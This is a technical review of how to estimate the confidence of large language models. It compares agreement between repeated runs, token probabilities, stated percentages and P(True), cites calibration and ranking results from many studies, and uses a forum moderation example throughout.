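An operator with an open model has both the labels and their probabilities after each trace, and can combine them in several ways. Suppose ten runs on the post about number 14 end in seven verdicts of "unsafe" and three of "safe", each with a label probability of 0.99:

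| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that say "unsafe" | 0.70 |
| Average probability of "unsafe" | 0.696 |
| Average probability of whichever label each run gave | 0.99 |

The top two methods both estimate the marginal probability of "unsafe". Averaging that probability across traces removes the randomness of drawing the final token, but this lowers the standard error only from 0.145 to 0.142 because almost all the variation in this example comes from the traces themselves. The gain would be larger if many traces ended without a clear conclusion.

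The bottom calculation misses disagreement between runs because it never compares their labels. Welch and colleagues tested a logarithmic version of it on their picture questions. For the Qwen3-VL-8B model trained to reason, it ranked maths answers almost at random, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.036, while agreement over the same number of runs scored 0.767. But on the expert exam it scored 0.556 and agreement scored 0.455, so the probabilities sometimes carry information that the count lacks.

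*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* multiplies the probabilities from different traces instead of averaging them. If the traces $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are independent, the expected product is a power of the marginal:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, r_i)\right] = p(y \mid x)^n$$

Rescaling turns a marginal of 0.696 for "unsafe" into 0.84 with $n=2$ and 0.96 with $n=4$. As $n$ grows, the probability of the most common label approaches 1, which amounts to taking a majority vote. This can be a good way to choose an answer, but an operator who read the 0.96 as a confidence would again be treating a 70–30 split as near-certain.

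### Is agreement calibrated?

Welch and colleagues compared the calibration of three scores: the answer's probability, the agreement rate over ten runs, and the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether it was confident. Without reasoning, the answer's probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 combinations of model and question set. When they prompted the models to reason, agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16. Here are the figures for Qwen3-VL-8B:

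| Questions | Answer probability, no reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Answer probability, reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.103 |
| General knowledge | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| Expert exam | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.336 |
| Maths | 0.214 | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.135 |

Reasoning lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16 combinations, but on the expert exam even the lowest ECE isn't low. On the animal breeds and general knowledge questions, the best-calibrated score in the row is the direct probability, which takes one short run instead of ten long ones. Reasoning didn't make the model more accurate on those two sets either. If moderation posts behave like the animal breeds, the operator is better off switching reasoning off and using a single log-probability.

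Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning can also make agreement between runs a less well-calibrated measure of confidence. Their base models were well calibrated when they answered maths questions at once, but became underconfident when they wrote out a solution first. Suppose 30 of 50 runs reach the right answer, and the other 20 give fifteen different wrong answers. The agreement rate is 60%, but if the most common answer is right on nearly every question like this, the confidence score should be close to 100%. On school maths problems, the right answer was usually the most common, but only by a weak plurality.

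This fits their theory that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers in advance. To test this, they trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. When the add-on learned to do this well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths problems and overconfident on competition problems, so a single correction for agreement rates wouldn't have worked on both.

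These findings may be consistent with each other. Reasoning often raises accuracy on hard problems, while variation between traces limits how often runs agree. This narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident chat model, but makes a base model that was already calibrated underconfident. A two-label task like the forum's leaves less room for underconfidence, because wrong verdicts must all be the same label instead of scattering across several.

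### When the runs share an error

Suppose the regulars on the forum have a running joke about "releasing the geese" on bad parkers, and the model mistakes the joke for a threat every time. Ten runs would all return "unsafe", giving an agreement rate of 100%, and a hundred runs would give the same rate.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often a majority vote over repeated runs is less accurate than a single run. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. The vote was less accurate on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 60%, a majority vote over 64 runs is almost never right.

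Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose sharply on a few questions. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that voting was harmless.

High agreement between runs was not a reliable sign that the answer was correct. On the questions where the runs agreed most, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, which is little better than guessing among four options and worse than its accuracy on the questions where its runs agreed least. Bahuguna also tried accepting the majority answer from eight runs if at least three-quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voting over 64 runs. This used about a third fewer runs and left accuracy almost unchanged.

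Bahuguna leaves the cause of this failure open. Runs of one model share the same training and prompt, so it's unsurprising that they can repeat the same mistake. Both models are small and did poorly on this test, and a stronger model would have fewer questions where its most frequent answer is wrong. But any model can fail this way on posts it misinterprets.

The label probabilities wouldn't have helped to settle the votes. When a Qwen run disagreed with the majority, its own letter still led by a median of at least 20.4 in log-probability, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. The size of this lead was slightly related to being right across different questions, but Bahuguna found no clear relation among runs on the same question. A score can therefore help an operator decide which posts to check without helping to choose between conflicting runs on one post.

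### Restarting a trace partway through

A more reliable way to test a run is to have the model redo the end of its reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace after three-quarters of its tokens, let the model write the rest again, and compared the two answers. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of competition maths and science problems.

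Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. For GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad science problems, right answers came back 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the test had the best AUROC for telling right runs from wrong ones on the same problem, ahead of several scores based on token probabilities and the model's own assessments.

The researchers then used the test to weight a vote. An answer that appears in both the original and the restarted trace gets a full vote, and an answer that appears in only one gets a smaller one. With just two possible answers, a trace that changes its mind adds the same small vote to each side, so only the traces that repeat themselves matter. If a share $\pi$ of runs is right, and right and wrong answers come back at rates $r_C$ and $r_W$, the right answer wins in the long run when

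$$\pi\, r_C > (1-\pi)\, r_W \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

At rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, the weighted vote would be correct if more than about 25% of the runs were right, whereas an ordinary vote needs more than 50%. In the experiments, weighted voting typically nearly matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

The method helped little on question sets where single runs were already almost as accurate as a large vote. On one such set, it used more tokens than ordinary voting, while stopping once one answer had a clear lead used far fewer. GPT-OSS-120B also repeated 61.7% of its wrong answers on one maths contest, so a shared error would often pass the test.

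The method needs no log-probabilities, but the operator must be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning trace, which isn't possible if the interface hides the reasoning. The experiment didn't include moderation or diagnosis, where a trace may be only a few sentences long.

### Confidence averaged along the trace

If the label's probability is uninformative after reasoning, the probabilities of the words leading up to it might still show where the model hesitated. A method called DeepConf gives every token in the trace a confidence based on the 20 most likely candidates at that position:

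$$c_t = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \ln p_t^{(j)}$$

When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very little, so $c_t$ is high. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest window average.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined 8,000 traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the score mostly measured how long the trace was:

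| Score, comparing runs on the same problem | AUROC, competition maths | AUROC, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The reason is partly statistical. Confidence drifts slowly up and down over hundreds of tokens, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a very low point. On the competition problems, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as traces grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the slow drift, the lowest average fell by only 0.15.

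That result came from one small model on maths problems, and results for larger models vary widely. Iwase and colleagues tested a version of DeepConf that uses only the end of the trace. On one maths contest, it ranked GPT-OSS-120B's runs slightly better than restarting did, with an AUROC of 0.728. For Ministral3-14B, its AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.42 on all four sets, so the more confident runs were more often wrong.

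Bahuguna measured another weakness of averaging uncertainty over a whole trace. In traces of about 600 tokens, removing the answer token barely changed the average, so the score mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Before using such a score, an operator should check whether it works better than the token count.

### Training a model to give its confidence twice

Repeated runs use a lot of compute, and a model that could state its chance of being right would need only one. Finlay and colleagues trained two of Cohere's models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write one confidence before the reasoning trace and another after the answer. During training, the model attempted each maths problem several times. Training rewarded the first confidence for being close to the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second for being close to 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was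 wrong.

On new maths problems, the 7B model's later confidence figure had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.208 before this training and 0.059 for the best method that trained only one figure. Its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.806. Rewarding the model only for correct answers gave an AUROC of 0.502, so its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

With the 30B model, training only the early confidence figure gave an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as the 0.022 from training both figures. But its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 from training both, so the early figure reflected little more than the model's overall accuracy.

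The researchers swapped the targets to check whether each figure needed its own. The swap slightly improved the 7B model's ECE on the original kind of maths problem, but worsened both models' ECE on three unfamiliar sets of questions. On trivia, for example, the 30B model's ECE was 0.256 instead of 0.111. This is good evidence that the targets matter when the questions change.

The training didn't make confidence reliable everywhere. On a set of obscure factual questions, which both models answered correctly about 5% of the time, the ECE was still 0.296 for the 7B model and 0.399 for the 30B model. The published scores cover only the later figure, so they don't show how accurate the early one is. The method also requires training the model, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use it.

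### Reasoning only when the direct answer is uncertain

Where reasoning is optional, the operator can ask for a direct verdict first and turn reasoning on only if confidence in that verdict is low. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, using seven question sets with GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. They tried four confidence scores: the average token probability of the direct answer, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, the probability that the model calls its own answer true, and the confidence figure the model states.

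With thresholds chosen on separate questions, the method could use reasoning on 25–30% fewer questions with about the same accuracy. It worked best on common-sense and knowledge questions. On school maths, direct answers were so often wrong that skipping the reasoning saved little.

None of the four scores was best for every model. The gap between the top two tokens and the average token probability worked well for GPT-OSS-20B, but the other two scores often did worse than choosing questions at random. For Qwen3-32B, the best score was the probability that the model called its answer true. For Qwen3-8B, none of the four consistently beat random choice. An operator would have to compare the scores on labelled posts before relying on any of them.

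On the forum, this arrangement would give each clear post one cheap verdict and leave money for ten runs with reasoning on each doubtful one. But the two groups would have different kinds of score. A direct probability of 0.9 and nine matching verdicts out of ten may correspond to very different error rates, and the second group consists entirely of posts the model found hard. The operator would need to fit a separate correction and threshold for each group.

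## Is stated confidence better than token probability?

Neither is better in general. Stated confidence often matches the model's actual accuracy more closely, especially when the model has to list several guesses. Token probability is often better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as long as the model answers without reasoning and researchers measure the probability under the same prompt that produced the answer. Studies have reached opposite conclusions partly because they used the same two names for different measurements.

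### Asking for a percentage

The best-known evidence for asking a model how confident it is comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models answered in a few words instead of choosing from a list, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the official one.

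In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. In other prompts, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability.

They wanted to compare these figures with the model's own probability for its answer, but many of the interfaces didn't return token probabilities. They therefore ran each question ten times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of runs that gave the most common one. In other words, the figure they compared with stated confidence was an agreement rate. These are the ECEs on the science questions:

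| Chat model | Agreement over 10 runs | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

A single stated percentage had a lower ECE than agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the four-guess version had a lower ECE than agreement in 14. Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of several guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Stated confidence could still be poorly calibrated. For example, GPT-4's single percentage had an ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA.

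The results for ranking were much more even. The researchers sorted the answers by confidence and measured accuracy among the most confident ones, gradually including less confident ones. By this measure, a single stated percentage and the four-guess version each beat agreement in only 8 of the 15 combinations. For Claude 1, agreement did better on all three datasets.

Agreement between runs can also be more overconfident than the token probabilities behind it. The Claude models ran with a default setting that samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. A one-token answer with a probability of 75% would then appear in all ten runs, giving an agreement rate of 100%.

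### When asking helps

Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2026) have since measured both in *LLM確信度推定の実証分析* ("An empirical analysis of LLM confidence estimation"), using the same kinds of prompt on newer models. For three GPT-4.1 models, they recorded token probabilities as well as agreement over ten runs. Token probability had a lower ECE than agreement in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.05 to 0.13. It also beat a single stated percentage in all six, on both ECE and AUROC. Stated confidence did better when the prompt asked for two guesses, with an ECE lower than token probability's in one combination and equal to it in two.

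So Tian and colleagues might have found a smaller advantage for stated confidence if they had compared it with real token probabilities. The newer study can't be used to confirm this or rule it out, because it used different models and drew its ten runs at a temperature of 0.7, which by itself raises agreement among the runs.

Its main aim was to find out when asking a model for its confidence works better than measuring agreement among its answers. On 300 of the SciQ questions, which need only one step of reasoning, asking for two guesses lowered GPT-4.1 mini's ECE from 0.20 to 0.10 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.76. For Llama 4, the ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.07 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. For Phi-4, agreement did better on both measures.

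Results were less consistent on questions that require combining several facts. On one set, when Llama 4 reasoned before answering and stating its confidence, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.36, compared with 0.55 for agreement. On a Japanese set, Phi-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57 with the same prompt, compared with 0.79 for agreement, although reasoning made its answers slightly more accurate.

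Ishii and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may teach models to state lower confidence when they are unsure, since they found no sign that Phi-4 had received such training. But Phi-4 was the only model in the group without signs of this training, and they had to guess how developers trained the others. The difference could equally come from Phi-4's size or training data.

### Asking whether an answer is true

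A third method is to ask the model whether an answer is true and read the probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, called P(True), and the software library that Guo and colleagues tested uses it by default. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the probability of "True" against that of "False".

If the model has called the parking post "unsafe" and then gives "True" 0.45 and "False" 0.05, the score is 0.90. This is still a label probability, but the question is now whether the verdict is right. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out that the score has the weaknesses of any first-token score. When Kadavath and colleagues gave their models no worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

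Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared this method with stated confidence on the MMLU exam questions. They didn't let the model choose an answer. Instead, they put each of the four options in turn into the model's reply and asked how confident it was in that option. These are the ECEs for the chat models with their normal template:

| Chat model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
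|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.233 | 0.513 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.214 | 0.654 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.194 | 0.676 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.655 | 0.713 | 0.548 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.318 | 0.677 | 0.456 |

The probability of "true" beat the stated percentage for all six models, though only narrowly for Gemma 3 4B, which did best with phrases such as "somewhat high". Only one of the four options is right, so a program that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, and several of the ECEs for stated percentages are close to that. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method.

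The probability of "true" wasn't good either. A program that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. Only Llama 3.1 70B's probability of "true" had a better Brier score, at 0.183.

This result is compatible with the one from Tian and colleagues. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer it is shown, and 90% of the answers it chooses itself are right. It would be perfectly calibrated on its own answers, but its ECE would be 0.65 if researchers asked about all four options. An operator who wants a verdict and a confidence from the same model needs to know how well calibrated it is on the answers it chooses. Testing all the options is closer to having the model check labels that moderators have already assigned.

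### Two scores for the same reply

The cleanest way to compare stated confidence with token probability is to take both from the same reply, as *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) did with nine models and 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. The prompt asked for the letter of the right answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no reasoning. The researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter each model gave.

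The letter's probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did for every model. The AUROCs were 0.87 against 0.70 for GPT-4o, 0.84 against 0.58 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.70 against 0.52 for GPT-3.5, which typically stated a confidence of 100. At the best cut-off for letter probability, GPT-4o was right on 98% of the answers above it and 66% of those below. At the best cut-off for stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. The researchers chose these cut-offs on the same questions, so the cut-offs would probably work slightly less well on new ones.

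The letter's probability had a less consistent advantage in calibration. Its Brier score was lower for all nine models, but only slightly for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). In the larger models, stated confidence sometimes had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the census questions, asking for a number had also improved most chat models' calibration without improving their ranking.

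Token probability compares less well with stated confidence on ordinary classification tasks. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* tested Qwen3-32B on classifying film reviews by sentiment, products by relevance to a search and questions by topic. Without reasoning, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.661 and an ECE of 0.235, compared with 0.623 and 0.283 for the label's token probability. Unlike in the medical study, the two scores came from different prompts, so the model may sometimes have given different labels for the same item.

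When the model reasoned first, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.529, while stated confidence stayed at 0.659. This is a poor test of token probability in general, because a label's probability after reasoning mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning trace. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence after reasoning was about as well calibrated as token probability, and often slightly better, for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They warn that their comparison has the same limitation.

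Which method scores higher can also depend on how the score is calculated. On the classification tasks, the researchers rejected the least confident predictions first and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. Many predictions share the same stated percentage, so an operator using a threshold must reject all of these or none. Researchers often ignore this constraint and draw straight lines between the points that a threshold can reach. With straight lines, stated confidence scored 0.758 and token probability 0.723. When the researchers used steps, which describe what a threshold can do, stated confidence fell to 0.713, below token probability, which still scored 0.723.

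The two kinds of score can also be combined. If $x_i$ is the first digit of the stated percentage and $x_{i+1}$ the second, the operator can average over the digits the model might have written:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_i=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_{i+1}=d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95, but its probabilities for the first digit were 0.8 for "9" and 0.2 for "8", and it was certain of the "5". The formula weights 95 and 85 by these probabilities, giving 93. Using the formula raised the accuracy measure to 0.736 and the AUROC to 0.670 with no extra runs, but it requires an interface that returns log-probabilities.

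Combining stated confidence with token probability makes sense because the stated percentage doesn't just repeat the token probability. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) found that token probability only partly explained stated confidence, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining a model's internal activity.

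### The same answer under different prompts

Differences in models and questions can't explain all the disagreement. Kim and Kang, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that whether stated confidence or token probability does better can change even when the answers and stated percentages stay the same. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. They used the one-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues, and the models answered in a few words and stated a probability.

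The researchers then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong mark fixed. They placed the answer after different texts and calculated how likely the model was to write it there. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the token score was the geometric mean:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an average AUROC of 0.702 throughout. The token scores changed with the text:

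| Text before the answer | Average token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Full confidence prompt, "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better on average when token probability was computed with only the question before the answer, but token probability ranked them better when it was computed with the prompt that had produced the answer. Using that prompt raised the token score's AUROC in all 20 combinations. In 8 of them, it also changed which score ranked answers better, by more than chance could easily explain.

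The average ECE barely moved, but the token scores changed a lot. They were usually too low after the bare question and always too high on average after the full prompt. Whether the full prompt gave better calibration therefore depended on the model's accuracy. It did in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those below. The prompt also changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations.

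To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time, with "Guess:" always opening the reply:

| User's message | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Adds an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Uses the confidence prompt without its request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Uses the full confidence prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

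The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference. Asking for a probability raised the scores but hardly affected the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably mattered because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a sentence. The probability of a two-word answer then depends partly on how likely the model is to be brief, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

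The results for lettered options fit this explanation. Every prompt asked for just a letter, and changing the rest of the prompt moved the ECE comparison by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B, it moved by 0.148 and 0.343. For each model, the same score gave the better ranking under every prompt. A forum operator who asks for a one-word label is closer to this case, so the choice of prompt may matter less than it did for short answers.

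The shift also appeared in all four datasets for Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, so larger models didn't remove the problem. It also didn't depend on using answers from the confidence prompt. When the researchers started with answers from the short-guess instruction, token scores ranked them best under that instruction, with an AUROC of 0.775. They recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer, because an operator would use it under that prompt.

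Published studies differ in whether the prompt they use to measure a probability or agreement rate mentions confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier studies, which used 15 methods. Nine methods used a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and six used one that did. For four of the 15, Kim and Kang had to infer this from the description of the method.

### Rating answers that someone else supplies

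Stated confidence also depends on which answer the model rates. Kim and Kang wrote an answer after "Guess:" and had the model add only the probability. For the same question, a correct answer received on average just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The correct answer received less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. Absurd answers, such as the answer to an unrelated question, received an average confidence of only 0.183.

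Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were right. When the researchers used that alternative as the correct answer, plausible wrong answers received slightly more confidence than it did.

This can be consistent with the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers, because that figure compares answers to different questions. A model can reach it by stating less confidence on hard questions, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The supplied answers tested that ability, and the all-options experiment also required it.

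An operator who wants a model to check moderators' labels should therefore test it on moderators' labels, because good results on the model's own verdicts are weak evidence that it can check theirs.

### Which score won in each study

The table separates calibration from ranking. "Token" means the probability of the answer or label, unless the second column names something else.

| Study | What it compared with stated confidence | Answers scored | Better calibrated | Better at ranking |
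|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Agreement over 10 runs | Short answers chosen under each method | Stated, in 12 of 15 cases with one guess (ECE) | Nearly even (accuracy among confident answers) |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Probability of "true" | All four options | Probability of "true", against percentages (ECE) | Not measured |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Token | The same chosen letter | Token in most cases (calibration error) | Token for all nine models (AUROC) |
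| Ishii and colleagues, one-step questions | Agreement over 10 runs | Short answers chosen under each method | Stated with two guesses for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4, agreement for Phi-4 (ECE) | Same pattern (AUROC) |
| *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, no reasoning | Token | Labels chosen under each prompt | Stated (ECE) | Stated by AUROC, token by accuracy after rejection |
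| Michael and colleagues | Token after reasoning | Chosen options | Often stated, slightly (ECE) | Not reported |
| Kim and Kang | Token under different prompts | The same short answers | Token on average, but it varied by case (ECE) | Stated after a bare question, token under the original prompt (AUROC) |

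## Why does stated confidence mislead?

When a chat model writes "unsafe, 95", it generates the 95 as text, just as it generated "unsafe". Experiments on models' internals show that the number draws on an assessment of the answer. But the number leaves out much of that assessment, because models favour a few round numbers and give higher ones when an answer appears to be their own. Chat training also tends to raise stated confidence by more than accuracy improves.

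### A few favoured numbers

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B classified film reviews by sentiment and stated its confidence in each label. It used only eight values across the whole dataset: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. Its stated confidence was exactly 95 for more than half of the reviews.

An operator can only set a threshold between the confidence values that the model uses. Rejecting the 205 reviews with the lowest stated confidence, 23.6% of the total, left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next 140 reviews all had the same stated confidence, so the operator couldn't use it to choose which of them to keep. Reaching 98% would mean rejecting all 140, for a total of 345 reviews (39.7%), which raised accuracy to 98.7%.

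The researchers found similar clustering on three other classification datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether or not the models reasoned first. Newer models also cluster their answers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

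Dai and Wang also changed the ends of the confidence scale. Someone who is 75% of the way from "no confidence" to "absolute certainty" should say 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, but 90 on a scale from 60 to 100. The models adapted poorly. Their answers stayed clustered near the top when the scale started at 60, and they still preferred round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73.

A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than the usual 0 to 100 for every model tested. For GPT-5.2, the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rose from 1.84 to 1.92. With a threshold that accepts 90% of right answers, that change would reduce the share of wrong answers accepted from about 29% to 26%. But the shorter scale has only 21 values, so an operator who needs fine thresholds has to get them another way.

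### Recovering finer scores from the digits

One way to get finer-grained confidence scores is to weight each digit the model could have written by its probability, as described in the comparison with token probability. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct scores for Qwen3-32B from eight to 630. An operator could then reject 28.1% of predictions, instead of 39.7%, to reach 98% accuracy on the rest. The new scores mostly kept the order of the written percentages (the rank correlation was 0.93) but broke many of the ties.

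The method is an approximation, because the second digit depends on the first. If $x_i$ is the first digit and $x_{i+1}$ the second, the exact average is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} P(x_i=d)\left(10d + \sum_{u=0}^{9} u\,P(x_{i+1}=u \mid x_i=d)\right)$$

An interface returns the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. The researchers use those probabilities for every possible first digit, which gives the simpler formula shown earlier.

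In the earlier example, the model wrote 95 but had a 20% chance of starting with "8". If a 0 would have followed the "8", the exact average is $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 80 = 92$. The approximation assumes a 5 would have followed instead, and gives 93. The error is at most nine times the total probability of the first digits the model didn't write, which is 1.8 points here.

The formula also requires each digit to be a separate token, and it needs log-probabilities. If the interface doesn't provide them, the operator can average the stated percentages from several runs. Averaging four runs was about as accurate as digit weighting (0.734 against 0.736 on the researchers' measure). But it cost 6.8 times as much as asking for a bare label, while digit weighting cost 1.7 times as much.

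### How ties distort comparisons

Scores with few values can also look better in published comparisons than they are in use. To compare methods, the researchers plotted accuracy against the share of predictions rejected and measured the area under the curve. Drawing the curve with straight lines instead of steps flatters scores with many ties, and for Qwen3-32B the choice changed the rank of all five methods:

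| Confidence score | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over four runs | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated percentages for two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average stated percentage over four runs | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Label's token probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Agreement fell the furthest because four runs give only a few possible scores. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 posts. All four runs agree on 80 of the posts, and 60 of those verdicts are right. The other 20 posts all have the same lower agreement rate. The operator can keep all 100 posts at 70% accuracy, keep only the 80 with full agreement at 75%, or keep none, which by convention counts as 100%.

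The 80 posts are tied, so keeping 40 of them at random would still give about 75% accuracy, whereas a straight line between the last two points puts it at 87.5%. The area is 0.845 with straight lines and 0.74 with steps, and the difference comes entirely from thresholds that don't exist. Token probabilities have almost no ties, so their result was the same either way.

### Confidence in its own answers

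The number also depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six open models about all four options of each exam question, they also tried moving the option from the model's reply to the user's message. These are the average increases in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| Way of asking | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
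|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The increase varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The average increases were smaller on questions about common misconceptions, at 8 to 11 points.

Chat models often defer to users, so they should have been more confident in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that the models instead trust an answer because they appear to have produced it. The two prompts also differed in a few words, such as "your answer" and "the answer", so the answer's position may not explain the whole effect.

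The remedy is to ask the model about its answer as if someone else had given it. After getting the verdict "unsafe", the forum's operator would start a new conversation, put the post and the verdict in the user's message, and ask how likely the verdict is to be correct. This takes a second request but no training and no access to log-probabilities.

Reframing lowered the ECE of Qwen3 30B's stated percentages from 0.676 to about 0.33, which is still a large error. It made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 70B.

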